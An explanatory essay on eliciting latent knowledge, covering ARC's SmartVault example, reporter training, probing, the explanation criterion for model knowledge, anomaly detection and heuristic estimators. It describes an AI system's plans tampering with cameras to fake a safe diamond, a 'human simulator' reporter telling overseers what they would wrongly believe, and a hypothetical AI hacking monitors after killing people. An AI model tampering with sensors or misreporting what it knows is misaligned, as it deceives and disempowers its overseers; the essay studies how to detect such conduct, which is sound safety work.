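# Defining what an AI model knows by the best explanation of its predictions

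## A camera that can be fooled, and a model that may know it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows when neither its outputs nor the sensors around it reveal the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, posed the problem under that name in 2021. The problem depends on what "knows" means. A model is a long calculation, and it is not obvious which facts about that calculation would make it true that the model knows, for example, that a camera is broken. One proposal that grew out of ARC's work, though ARC's researchers never offered it as a finished definition, is that a model knows a fact if the best explanation of its behavior has to mention that fact. The example ARC used to introduce ELK shows why someone would want such a definition.

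### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It contains many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them.

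A predictor takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor. Another model, which has learned to imitate human evaluators, scores each predicted video by how good it looks, and the vault carries out the sequence with the best score. A person could follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated.

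The predictor is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input. The input distribution is the range of inputs under consideration and how often each kind occurs. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights, a method called gradient descent. The predictor's loss is low when the predicted video matches the recorded one, and it includes no term for the diamond itself.

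The search has the same blind spot. It gives the same score to a plan that stops the robber, a plan that lets the robber leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it, and a plan that puts a convincing fake in its place, because all three lead to a video of a diamond on a pedestal. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping a skilled robber, the search may well settle on a plan that fools the camera, even though no one designed the system to deceive its owner. Interfering with sensors so that they show a good outcome that did not happen is called sensor tampering.

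More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install them, but they were unwilling to rely on them. A capable enough search could find a plan that defeats all the sensors together, and an owner who has to keep adding cameras to guard the diamond against the security system itself is already in danger. Mark Xu later gave an extreme example in an interview with Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An AI system kills nearly everyone and hacks the heartbeat monitors and cameras so that they keep showing healthy people. A single survivor, locked in a box with access to every sensor ever made, could not tell that the others were dead.

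Researchers have also built small experimental versions of the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four text datasets for language models. Each comes with a model that predicts the measurements accurately, a trusted set of inputs on which the overseers understand events well enough to avoid tampering, and a wider untrusted set on which tampering sometimes happens without the overseers knowing when. The task is to pick out the cases where the good outcome really occurred from those where every measurement is good.

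### Two reporters with the same score

After the tampering, the camera no longer shows what is in the room. A predictor that still gets the video right must, it seems, have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. This is why one might say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The case for saying it knows where the diamond went is weaker. The predictor has to keep track of whatever feeds the camera, but it may not need to keep track of the diamond, since a camera that plays a recording shows the same thing wherever the diamond is.

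If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the search could discard every plan for which the answer was no. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train it on situations they can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter would still give true answers in situations that no person can check.

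To see how the hope could fail, they supposed that the predictor and the human evaluators both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The two nets need not contain the same variables. The predictor might have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points, sets the person's variable to match and answers from that. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both terms to explain ELK.

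The two reporters give the same answers to the training questions, because people are right about those questions. They therefore have the same loss, and the training data don't steer gradient descent toward either one. If the people who write the answers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake. Otherwise, their answers differ only when the vault tampers in a way that nobody could spot. Then the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

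Christiano and colleagues illustrate the gap with numbers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the vault stops the robber and a 1 percent chance that the sensors are tampered with. Then consider only the plans that share some innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same location in computer memory, which can corrupt the neighboring memory and help to hijack the camera. The predictor has learned this and puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent for these plans, while a person who notices the feature but not its significance leaves it at 1 percent. The predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe half the time. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for successful defense. The human simulator starts from the prediction that the diamond will look safe on video half the time and explains it as a person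 would. A person thinks tampering and defense equally likely, so the simulator reports 25 percent for each, even though the predictor gives successful defense only a 1 percent chance.

Much of the 2021 work is a search for some other feature of training that could break the tie. Rewarding simple reporters fails when the predictor is large enough. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two. Another possible test is based on the numbers above. The human simulator treats tampering and defense as rival explanations of one video, so it almost never reports both together (0.5 percent of the time, against about 6 percent if the two were independent), and an overseer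 could penalize that pattern. The authors suspected that a reporter could learn to fake the right pattern, though they called their argument for this far from watertight. Throughout, they rejected a method if they found a single plausible case in which it fails.

Some tools now do a reporter's job for language models. Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. They have recovered information that was absent from the text the other model was reading, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives evidence that an oracle can acquire blind spots for particular concepts when its training includes activations from a model that keeps a word secret. Natural language autoencoders translate an activation into a passage of text and then try to rebuild the activation from the passage. In testing them, *Evaluating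 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats knowledge as latent when the model "can't or won't state" it when asked, and checks this with 32 phrasings of the question. That is a workable rule for picking test cases, but it leaves open what makes the unstated information knowledge.

### Why outputs and probes do not settle it

The SmartVault is designed so that the predicted video is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the outputs don't help us tell what the model knows. The same difficulty can arise without being designed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems and asked it to answer YES or NO on whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions did. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually a switch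 from positive to negative or the reverse. The model answered YES every time, which gave it 50 percent accuracy. Anyone judging by the answers alone would think that the model could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict some fact from a network's activations. They used a very simple probe and tested it on logical structures that were not in its training data. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, it ranked the valid one higher about 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of this information also reached the last step, where the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO. The gap between these scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 89 percent of the time. However, the YES score was higher on every problem, so the model always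 answered YES. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the cutoff by one fitted number, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. These measurements are the same whether or not we say the model knew the answers before the shift.

Other probes have given similar results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the activations of Llama-3-8B, another small language model, to separate true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. These results might suggest that a model knows whatever a probe can read. Villuri and colleagues adopt a similar definition, on which a model knows something to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations.

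A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether information is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it for its prediction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) collects further criticisms, including that a probe's score mixes what the probe itself learned with what the network encodes. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free answers, as they do in most published probing studies, a baseline that used ten features of the visible text and no activations did as well as the probes or better. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the network may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

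The SmartVault raises a worse problem, which better statistics would not solve. A probe needs labeled examples, and people can label only situations they understand. In those situations, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are either both true or both false. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect either one, so it has the same ambiguity as the reporter. Christiano and colleagues raised this worry for the simplest case, in which a researcher finds a single neuron that seems to represent the diamond but actually represents what a human will think. They suggested that one might rule this out by looking at how the neuron relates to other neurons, and so at what part it plays in the computation.

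### Clear cases in place of a definition

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge. They listed some informal signs of it, which they did not claim were necessary, and otherwise relied on cases in which nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. If the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because the plan is to swap the real one for a fake, and the reporter says that the diamond never left, the reporter has clearly failed. If the plan instead replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, whether anyone has stolen the diamond is a matter of definition. They set such cases aside.

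This was enough for the way they worked. One researcher would propose a training method, and another would look for a situation in which it goes wrong. Every method they considered failed in some clear case, so they never needed to decide an unclear one. They expected debatable cases to arise only after a good deal of progress, and until then human judgment was to be the "ultimate arbiter."

Judgment of this kind works well for showing that a method is bad. It is much less useful to someone who has a real network, with no labeled Bayes net inside it, and wants to know whether to believe a reporter's answer that the diamond is safe. A definition of knowledge would have to work in that case. Given the network's weights, the inputs it runs on and a claim such as "the diamond is gone", the definition would have to specify what must be true of the computation for the network to know the claim.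 It would not be enough for the network to hold information from which a clever probe could work out the claim, or to represent what a person watching the screen would believe.

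## The proposal: a model knows what its best explanation must mention

The explanation criterion is one attempt at such a definition. Under it, a model knows a fact if the best explanation of its behavior must invoke that fact. Applying the criterion to a real network requires specifying the model, the behavior, an input distribution, a standard for explanations, and the fact. The model is a fixed set of weights. The behavior is a regularity in the model's outputs, such as "the predicted video shows a diamond" or "the ten predicted sensor readings agree". This regularity holds over the input distribution and may fail outside it. The standard determines which explanations are good enough to be acceptable. The fact might be "the diamond is on the pedestal".

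Under the proposed criterion, a model M knows a fact P, relative to a behavior B on an input distribution D, if every good enough explanation of why M shows B on D invokes P. An explanation invokes P if it relies on P as a step, rather than mentioning it in passing, and no longer accounts for B without that step.

The short wording requires only the best explanation to mention P, while the long one requires every good enough explanation to mention it. The two are equivalent when the standard is so high that only one explanation meets it. Otherwise the long wording is stricter, because the model doesn't know P if even one good enough explanation leaves P out. Under either wording, knowledge is relative to a behavior. A model could know about the diamond relative to its predictions of what the camera will show, but not relative to its predictions of the room's temperature.

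### Ten sensors that always agree

Suppose a predictor forecasts whether each of ten sensors in the vault will read "safe" or "not safe". Midway through its computation, it sets a single variable, v, which is "safe" on 90 percent of inputs. All ten predictions copy v. The behavior to explain is that the ten predictions agree on every input.

Someone who tries to explain this without v can observe that each sensor reads "safe" 90 percent of the time, but has no connection between the sensors to point to, so they treat the ten readings as independent. All ten would then read "safe" with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and all ten would read "not safe" with probability one in ten billion. The sensors would therefore disagree on about 65 percent of inputs, but in fact they always agree. If this explanation were right, even twenty agreements in a row would have a probability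 below one in a billion.

The account gets the average right, at nine "safe" readings per input, but gets the spread wrong. The real count is always ten or zero, so its variance is 9, while ten independent sensors would give a variance of 0.9. Adding v, with a link from it to each reading, completely explains the agreement among the readings.

Two other explanations account for the agreement without mentioning v, and "good enough" has to rule out both. One is that each prediction after the first copies the one before it. This fits the outputs perfectly, but it is false of this network, which computes every reading from v. The explanation therefore has to describe the weights as well as the outputs. The other is a list of the network's results on every possible input. The list would be accurate but would never single out v, and only a limit on the length of explanations excludes it.

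The choice of inputs matters too. If v were "safe" on every input, each sensor would always read "safe", and an explanation that treats the sensors as unrelated would predict perfect agreement, leaving nothing for a shared variable to explain. If v is "safe" on 99 percent of inputs, the explanation without v already predicts agreement on about 90 percent of inputs. So it is hard to show that a model knows the diamond is safe with data in which the diamond is almost always safe. Even when v is "safe" on 90 percent of inputs, the argument shows only that a good explanation needs one shared variable, not that this variable stands for the diamond's safety.

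### What the 2021 work already contained

Christiano and colleagues used reasoning of the same form in 2021, though they did not state this criterion. They credited the predictor with "knowing" about tampering because its success in predicting the video would otherwise have no explanation.

They also listed seven informal signs that, together, strongly suggest a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Four concern the question and the answers: the question is about something concrete in the world, the two answers are very different, people roughly understand the thing's observable effects, and the model understands how people use the words.

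The other three concern the fact's role in the model's predictions. One is that some outputs would have had a very different loss if the fact had been different. Another is that some feature of the computation must be reliably correlated with the fact, and this correlation must cause the model's lower loss. The last is that, on the particular input, the model's output must fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the model's stated answer was true, and the same feature must be the reason.

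Suppose a robber in the SmartVault takes the diamond and hacks the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen, but the reporter answers that the camera is working normally. A working camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the forecast was correct because of the feature that tracks the hacking. A probe alone can't establish that the forecast depends on that feature.

Christiano and colleagues did not think the seven features were sufficient for knowledge, because they could imagine a case that had all seven but where, intuitively, the model still didn't know. Their tests also concern why the model's predictions are right, since loss measures success. The explanation criterion is about why the model makes the predictions it makes, so it applies equally well to a mistake the model makes regularly.

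Elsewhere in the same work, they tried to say which questions a reporter has to get right, and they emphasized why things look as they do. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If nobody has touched it, it looks the same because chairs stay as they are. If someone has swapped it for a copy, it looks the same because that person picked a matching copy. If someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

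Some outputs don't need such an explanation. If Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says 7, most people are content to call the choice random. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, they would explain his answer by saying that he learned it and remembers it. That explanation would be false if a tiny machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain had worked out the answer and made him say it.

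### Reasons for consistency

The closest precursor to the criterion is a strategy that Christiano and colleagues called examining the "reasons" for consistency. They said it was probably the approach they were most excited about, but that it was unfortunately pretty vague.

A reporter is consistent if its answers fit together as a person would expect. For example, if it puts the diamond in the room at ten minutes, it should usually put it there at eleven minutes too. Both the direct translator and the human simulator can pass this check, but for different reasons. The predictor must contain some structure that links the diamond's location at one moment to its location at the next, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure. The human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story that would account for the video.

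In this proposal, a reason is a way of verifying that the model probably has some property. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the entire computation on many inputs and checking each time. Often a much shorter reason exists. For example, one neuron might represent "diamond in the room at ten minutes" and another "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", with a large weight connecting them. Looking at the two neurons and the weight is enough to see why the answers agree, without running the model thousands of times.

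If people could find such reasons, training could look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and favor short reasons. The authors also had the more philosophical idea that a reporter's consistency is some evidence that it has correctly matched the predictor's concepts to a person's, since a random reporter would be unlikely to be consistent. But if we look inside and find machinery that searches for consistent answers, that machinery explains the consistency, which is then no longer evidence of a correct match.

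### Explaining by training and explaining by mechanism

Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted almost entirely to this approach. In November 2022, Christiano described the result in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an ARC post about joint work with Xu. He considered a model that predicts a diamond sitting undisturbed in the vault. The prediction is a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it stays the same over time. He gave two kinds of answer to why the model predicts this.

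One answer is that people trained the model to match reality, and in reality the recordings have this pattern. Christiano called this the teleological explanation. The mechanistic explanation leaves out where the model came from and describes how its weights, run on this distribution of inputs, produce the pattern. He thought a mechanistic explanation should always be possible, because the weights "screen off" the training process. Training affects the outputs only through the weights, so once we have the weights and the inputs, we don't need the training history to explain the outputs.

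The criterion needs a mechanistic explanation. A teleological explanation can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because the same people could have trained either one on the same answers. An explanation that covers where the training data came from would also attribute knowledge too easily. Real sensors agree because the diamond either is safe or isn't, so explaining the training data requires mentioning the diamond. Even a table that had only memorized the data would then "know" about the diamond as well as any other model.

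Two accurate predictors can have different mechanistic explanations. Christiano imagined a simple predictor that treats objects as basic and assumes their properties are stable. He also imagined a more complex one that simulates physics, in which a diamond is one stable arrangement of atoms that reflects photons. He did not expect anyone to prove from the complex predictor's weights that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next, but he hoped for an explanation in some weaker sense than proof.

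Christiano also worked through a smaller version of the ten-sensor case, with a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In his diagram, "the diamond is safe" affects both sensors, so their readings vary together. He concluded that any explanation of this joint variation on the training data must include the link to it from variation in "the diamond is safe". This is the closest he comes in the post to saying that a good explanation must invoke a fact. But the argument relies partly on the labels he had already given the diagram's nodes, and a real network has no labels.

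The meaning of "mechanistic" is not fully settled. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher speaking only for himself writes that ARC uses the word without a clear definition. Usually, it means that an argument may not assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, either in the whole model or in any of its components. By this rule, tracing all ten sensor readings back to v is a mechanistic argument, but concluding that the sensors will always agree because they have agreed a thousand times is not.

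### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for mechanisms of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released for public use in 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training.

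Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original and uses 30 million artificial features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on this text and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to activate the features for saying "Austin". There is also a more direct path from the question to the answer.

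The diagram describes the replacement, so they tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. To find the features for California, they ran the same text with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they then suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas text, the model answered "Sacramento".

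This is good evidence that the answer depends on the Texas step. If the model had only memorized the sentence about Dallas, a probe might still have found "Texas" in its activations, but replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. That result is hard to explain without mentioning Texas.

It is harder to say whether every good enough explanation has to mention Texas. On one fixed piece of text the model always answers "Austin", and the shortcut alone might explain that. The criterion is easier to apply to a wider behavior, such as naming the right capital for cities in many different states. The swap shows that the shortcut was not strong enough to preserve the answer "Austin", but the researchers intervened strongly on the activations, which could override a shortcut that would normally be enough. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model reasons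 in two steps and did not set out to define what it knows. They report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the texts they try, and that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model is doing.

### Who has claimed what

The closest thing to a one-sentence definition of knowledge in this discussion comes from a critic, Ramana Kumar. In a comment on Christiano's November 2022 AI Alignment Forum post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), Kumar wrote that the approach looked like simply defining "the predictor knows P" to mean that there is a mechanistic explanation of the outputs that starts from an assumption of P in the predictor's world model. This was part of his complaint that the approach could not be shown to be false.

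Kumar's version requires only that such an explanation exists, which is a weak requirement. Suppose that the vault's predictor also keeps track of the weather, and that rain makes robberies slightly less likely. Someone could write an explanation of why the ten sensors agree that starts from the rain and then reaches the readings through v. Everything in it might be true, but the agreement would follow just as well without the rain. The word "must" in the explanation criterion is meant to exclude such unnecessary details.

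Christiano rejected the complaint and defended a different claim, a "fuzzier philosophical claim" that relies on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and later findings can overturn it. His claim concerns the small heuristic arguments that account for what the model does in training. If all of them still hold for a new input, he argued, the model does not know of anything strange about that input.

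This is weaker than a definition because it gives only a necessary condition for knowledge. If the model knows that something unusual is happening, at least one small heuristic argument explains the training behavior and fails to apply to the new input. The condition also covers only knowledge that something unusual is happening, not knowledge of where the diamond is.

Christiano also kept the ordinary meaning of "know". He proposed to test his claim by searching for cases in which people judge that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. That test would make no sense if heuristic arguments defined what a model knows. He ultimately cared about whether training could produce a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors while no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the mechanism behind the good readings on trusted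 inputs. He described "know" as an intuitive waypoint that one could skip if it caused trouble.

All of these versions depend on what counts as an explanation, and according to the November 2022 post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not yet have an adequate notion of one. Christiano's main candidate was a formal theory of heuristic arguments. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, says it is "always a little fuzzy" what it means to have explained a model's behavior sufficiently well. To make the goal concrete, ARC chose two tasks that a good explanation should help with: estimating the probability of very rare outputs, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that arises by a different mechanism from the normal one. Progress on anomaly detection has been slow. The *Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned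 the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while working on why models reach a low loss at all.

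## Heuristic arguments as explanations of a network

Heuristic arguments were Christiano's main candidate for the explanations the criterion requires. They are a compromise between mathematical proofs and explanations in words.

Proof is too strict a standard for explaining a network. To prove that the vault's ten predicted sensor readings always agree, someone would have to rule out every exception, including one that depends on an unlikely combination of weights and occurs once in a trillion inputs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, doubted that it is reasonable to ask for formal proofs, even of simple facts about tiny networks. One of their examples is a frictionless pool table where fifteen balls start on the left half and move off in random directions. It is fairly easy to estimate that after twenty seconds each ball is about equally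 likely to be on either half. Similar estimates would be badly wrong for a physical system that gave rise to life, so proving one for a large system would require proving that life was unlikely to evolve there.

An explanation in words is too imprecise for a program to check, and people disagree about which explanations are satisfying. Such an explanation may not exist, because a network need not work in a way that people can follow. ARC does not think it is safe to assume that humans will be able to understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

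Sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the results, avoids both problems but doesn't explain the network's behavior. If the ten readings agree on a thousand random inputs, they almost certainly agree on most others, but we could conclude the same about a network that somebody had scrambled to hide how it works. A program should be able to check a heuristic argument, as it can check a proof, but later findings can overturn the argument's conclusion.

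### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument combines ordinary deduction with a default guess about quantities whose relationship we don't know. If we know the average of X and the average of Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying the two averages. Similarly, we estimate the probability that two events both happen by multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially the same form in 2012.

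Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we presume the two events are independent, the probability is 1/(ln N)², and there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit, so under this presumption there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

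The same argument gives the same answer for x and x + 1, but in that case the answer is wrong. One of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighboring primes. The probability of 1 accounted for luck but not for the possibility that someone would notice a connection between the two numbers. For twin primes, the connections that mathematicians have noticed so far raise the estimate by only about 30 percent. One is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

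Sometimes a wrong prediction suggests that a heuristic argument has missed something. A similar argument predicts about three solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ among positive whole numbers up to a million, but there are none. Under the argument, the chance of finding none was only about 5 percent. The argument had missed that a fixed formula turns any solution into a larger one, and that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no solutions at all, and the estimated probability that one exists drops from 1 to 0.

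### An estimator that takes a list of arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and it confirms the statement, refutes it, or gives no verdict if the proof is invalid. Christiano and colleagues want an equivalent program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal expression for some quantity and a list of arguments, and it always returns a best guess. With an empty list it returns a default, and each new argument may change the answer. The estimator does not search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it is given.

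*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without further information, each digit can be treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its average is 4.5 and the estimated total for the twenty digits is 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

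Each proof changes the guess for one digit and leaves the other guesses at 4.5. An opinion pollster would instead treat the first few digits as evidence about the rest. The 2022 paper calls the pollster's reasoning inductive. It focuses mainly on deductive estimators, which work forward from the definition of the quantity. The paper could not define this distinction formally, and a program that merely samples also fits its definition of an estimator.

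A list of the network's results on every input counts as a deductive argument, but Christiano and colleagues consider it a bad explanation because each entry is a separate coincidence. ARC's surprise accounting turns this objection into a score.

### Passing averages and covariances through a circuit

We can treat a simple network as a circuit, a fixed series of steps that each add or multiply two earlier results. The inputs vary at random in a known way, and we want to estimate the average output.

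The crudest method, mean propagation, keeps only an estimated average for each step. When a step adds two results, the method adds their averages, which introduces no error. When a step multiplies two results, the method multiplies their averages, which is the presumption of independence and can be wrong. For example, if an input z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of z times z is 1, but mean propagation gives 0.

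Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of every pair of steps. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if the two tend to be high together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The average of a product is then exactly the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives the right answer of 1 for the average of z times z.

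However, the method also needs the covariance of the new product XY with every other step W. That depends on how X, Y and W vary as a group of three, and the method keeps track only of pairs. It fills the gap with another default:

Cov(XY, W) = (average of X) × Cov(Y, W) + (average of Y) × Cov(X, W)

This is correct if X, Y and W follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables, and is otherwise a guess.

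Cumulants extend the same idea to larger groups. The cumulant of one quantity is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three, written K(X, Y, Z), is what remains of the average of XYZ after subtracting everything that the averages and covariances account for:

K(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Here E means "the average of". Larger groups have cumulants defined in the same way. If some members of a group are independent of all the others, the group's cumulant is 0, so 0 is the natural default when we know nothing about a group.

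Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit step by step and calculates the cumulants that involve each new step from those of earlier steps. A large circuit has far too many groups of steps to calculate a cumulant for each, so the estimator takes an argument, which is a list of groups. It calculates the cumulants of the groups on the list and sets the rest to 0. If two people supply different lists, it merges them.

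### A regularity that no pair reveals

Suppose three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The circuit calculates a = x1x2, b = x2x3 and c = x1x3. We want the average of abc.

Each input has an average of 0, so mean propagation gives 0 for a, b, c and abc. Covariance propagation also gives 0. The covariance of a and b is the average of x1 times x2² times x3. Since x2² is always 1, this equals the average of x1x3, which is 0. The other two pairs work the same way. Any two of a, b and c are independent, like two separate coin tosses.

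The true average of abc is 1, because abc equals x1² times x2² times x3² and each square is 1 for every input. Every term after the first in the formula for K(a, b, c) is 0, so the third-order cumulant is also 1 and accounts for the whole average. Studying the three quantities two at a time would not reveal that any two of them determine the third.

Adding the group {a, b, c} to the list is not enough, because the estimator still has to calculate its cumulant from the circuit. To calculate K(a, b, c), the propagation rule replaces a with the two inputs that it multiplies, which gives the group {x1, x2, b, c}. If this group is not on the list, the estimator sets its cumulant to 0 and the final answer is 0 again. A successful argument therefore also has to list the intermediate groups. The result is then the product of the variances of x1, x2 and x3, which is 1.

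### What it means for an argument to include a fact

In cumulant propagation, we can say that an argument includes a relation among some steps if the group of those steps is on its list. The argument depends on the relation if removing the group changes the estimate. In the example, removing {a, b, c} changes the estimate for abc from 1 to 0. The explanation criterion needs to require dependence, because anyone can add groups to the list that don't change the estimate.

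The ten sensors work in a similar way. With "safe" written as 1 and "not safe" as 0, the shared variable v is 1 on 90 percent of inputs, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Every reading copies v, so each reading has a variance of 0.09 and any two readings have a covariance of 0.09. The estimator gets these numbers by tracing the readings back to v. The variance of the number of "safe" readings is then 100 × 0.09 = 9, which is correct. Without the covariances between different readings, the estimate falls to 0.9, the variance of the count for ten unrelated sensors.

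This argument includes v, v's variance and v's links to the ten readings. It doesn't include the sentence "the diamond is safe", because the calculation is the same whatever v stands for.

The 2024 paper describes heuristic arguments for neural networks more broadly, as models of how a network's activations are distributed. On that view, an argument includes a relation if that relation is built into the model. For the sensors, this would be a model in which the readings and v always match.

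### What a good estimator would have to do

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that they wanted an estimator to have:

- If the quantity is a constant, the estimate is that constant.
- The estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y, and likewise for other multiples.
- A proof that X is at least 0 can become an argument, and once this argument is on the list, the estimate of X is never negative.
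- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they stated the ones about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities only informally. Cumulant propagation satisfies every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9. If the covariance of X with Z is not on the list, cumulant propagation sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. The researchers did not know how to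 make similar corrections for larger groups of variables without an exponential slowdown.

They did not require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even valid arguments can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed. For some badly behaved quantities, even a debate between two people arguing for opposite answers does not lead to the right one. How far an estimate can be trusted therefore depends on how the arguments were chosen.

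The 2024 paper also proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict. The idea comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, which implies that your best guess today of tomorrow's best guess is today's best guess. The corresponding property for estimators is called iterated estimation. In the digits example, an estimator that has seen only the proof for 101 gives 90.5, so its estimate of what it will give after seeing the proof for 102 should also be 90.5. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that an estimator's guess about one quantity not help predict its error about another.

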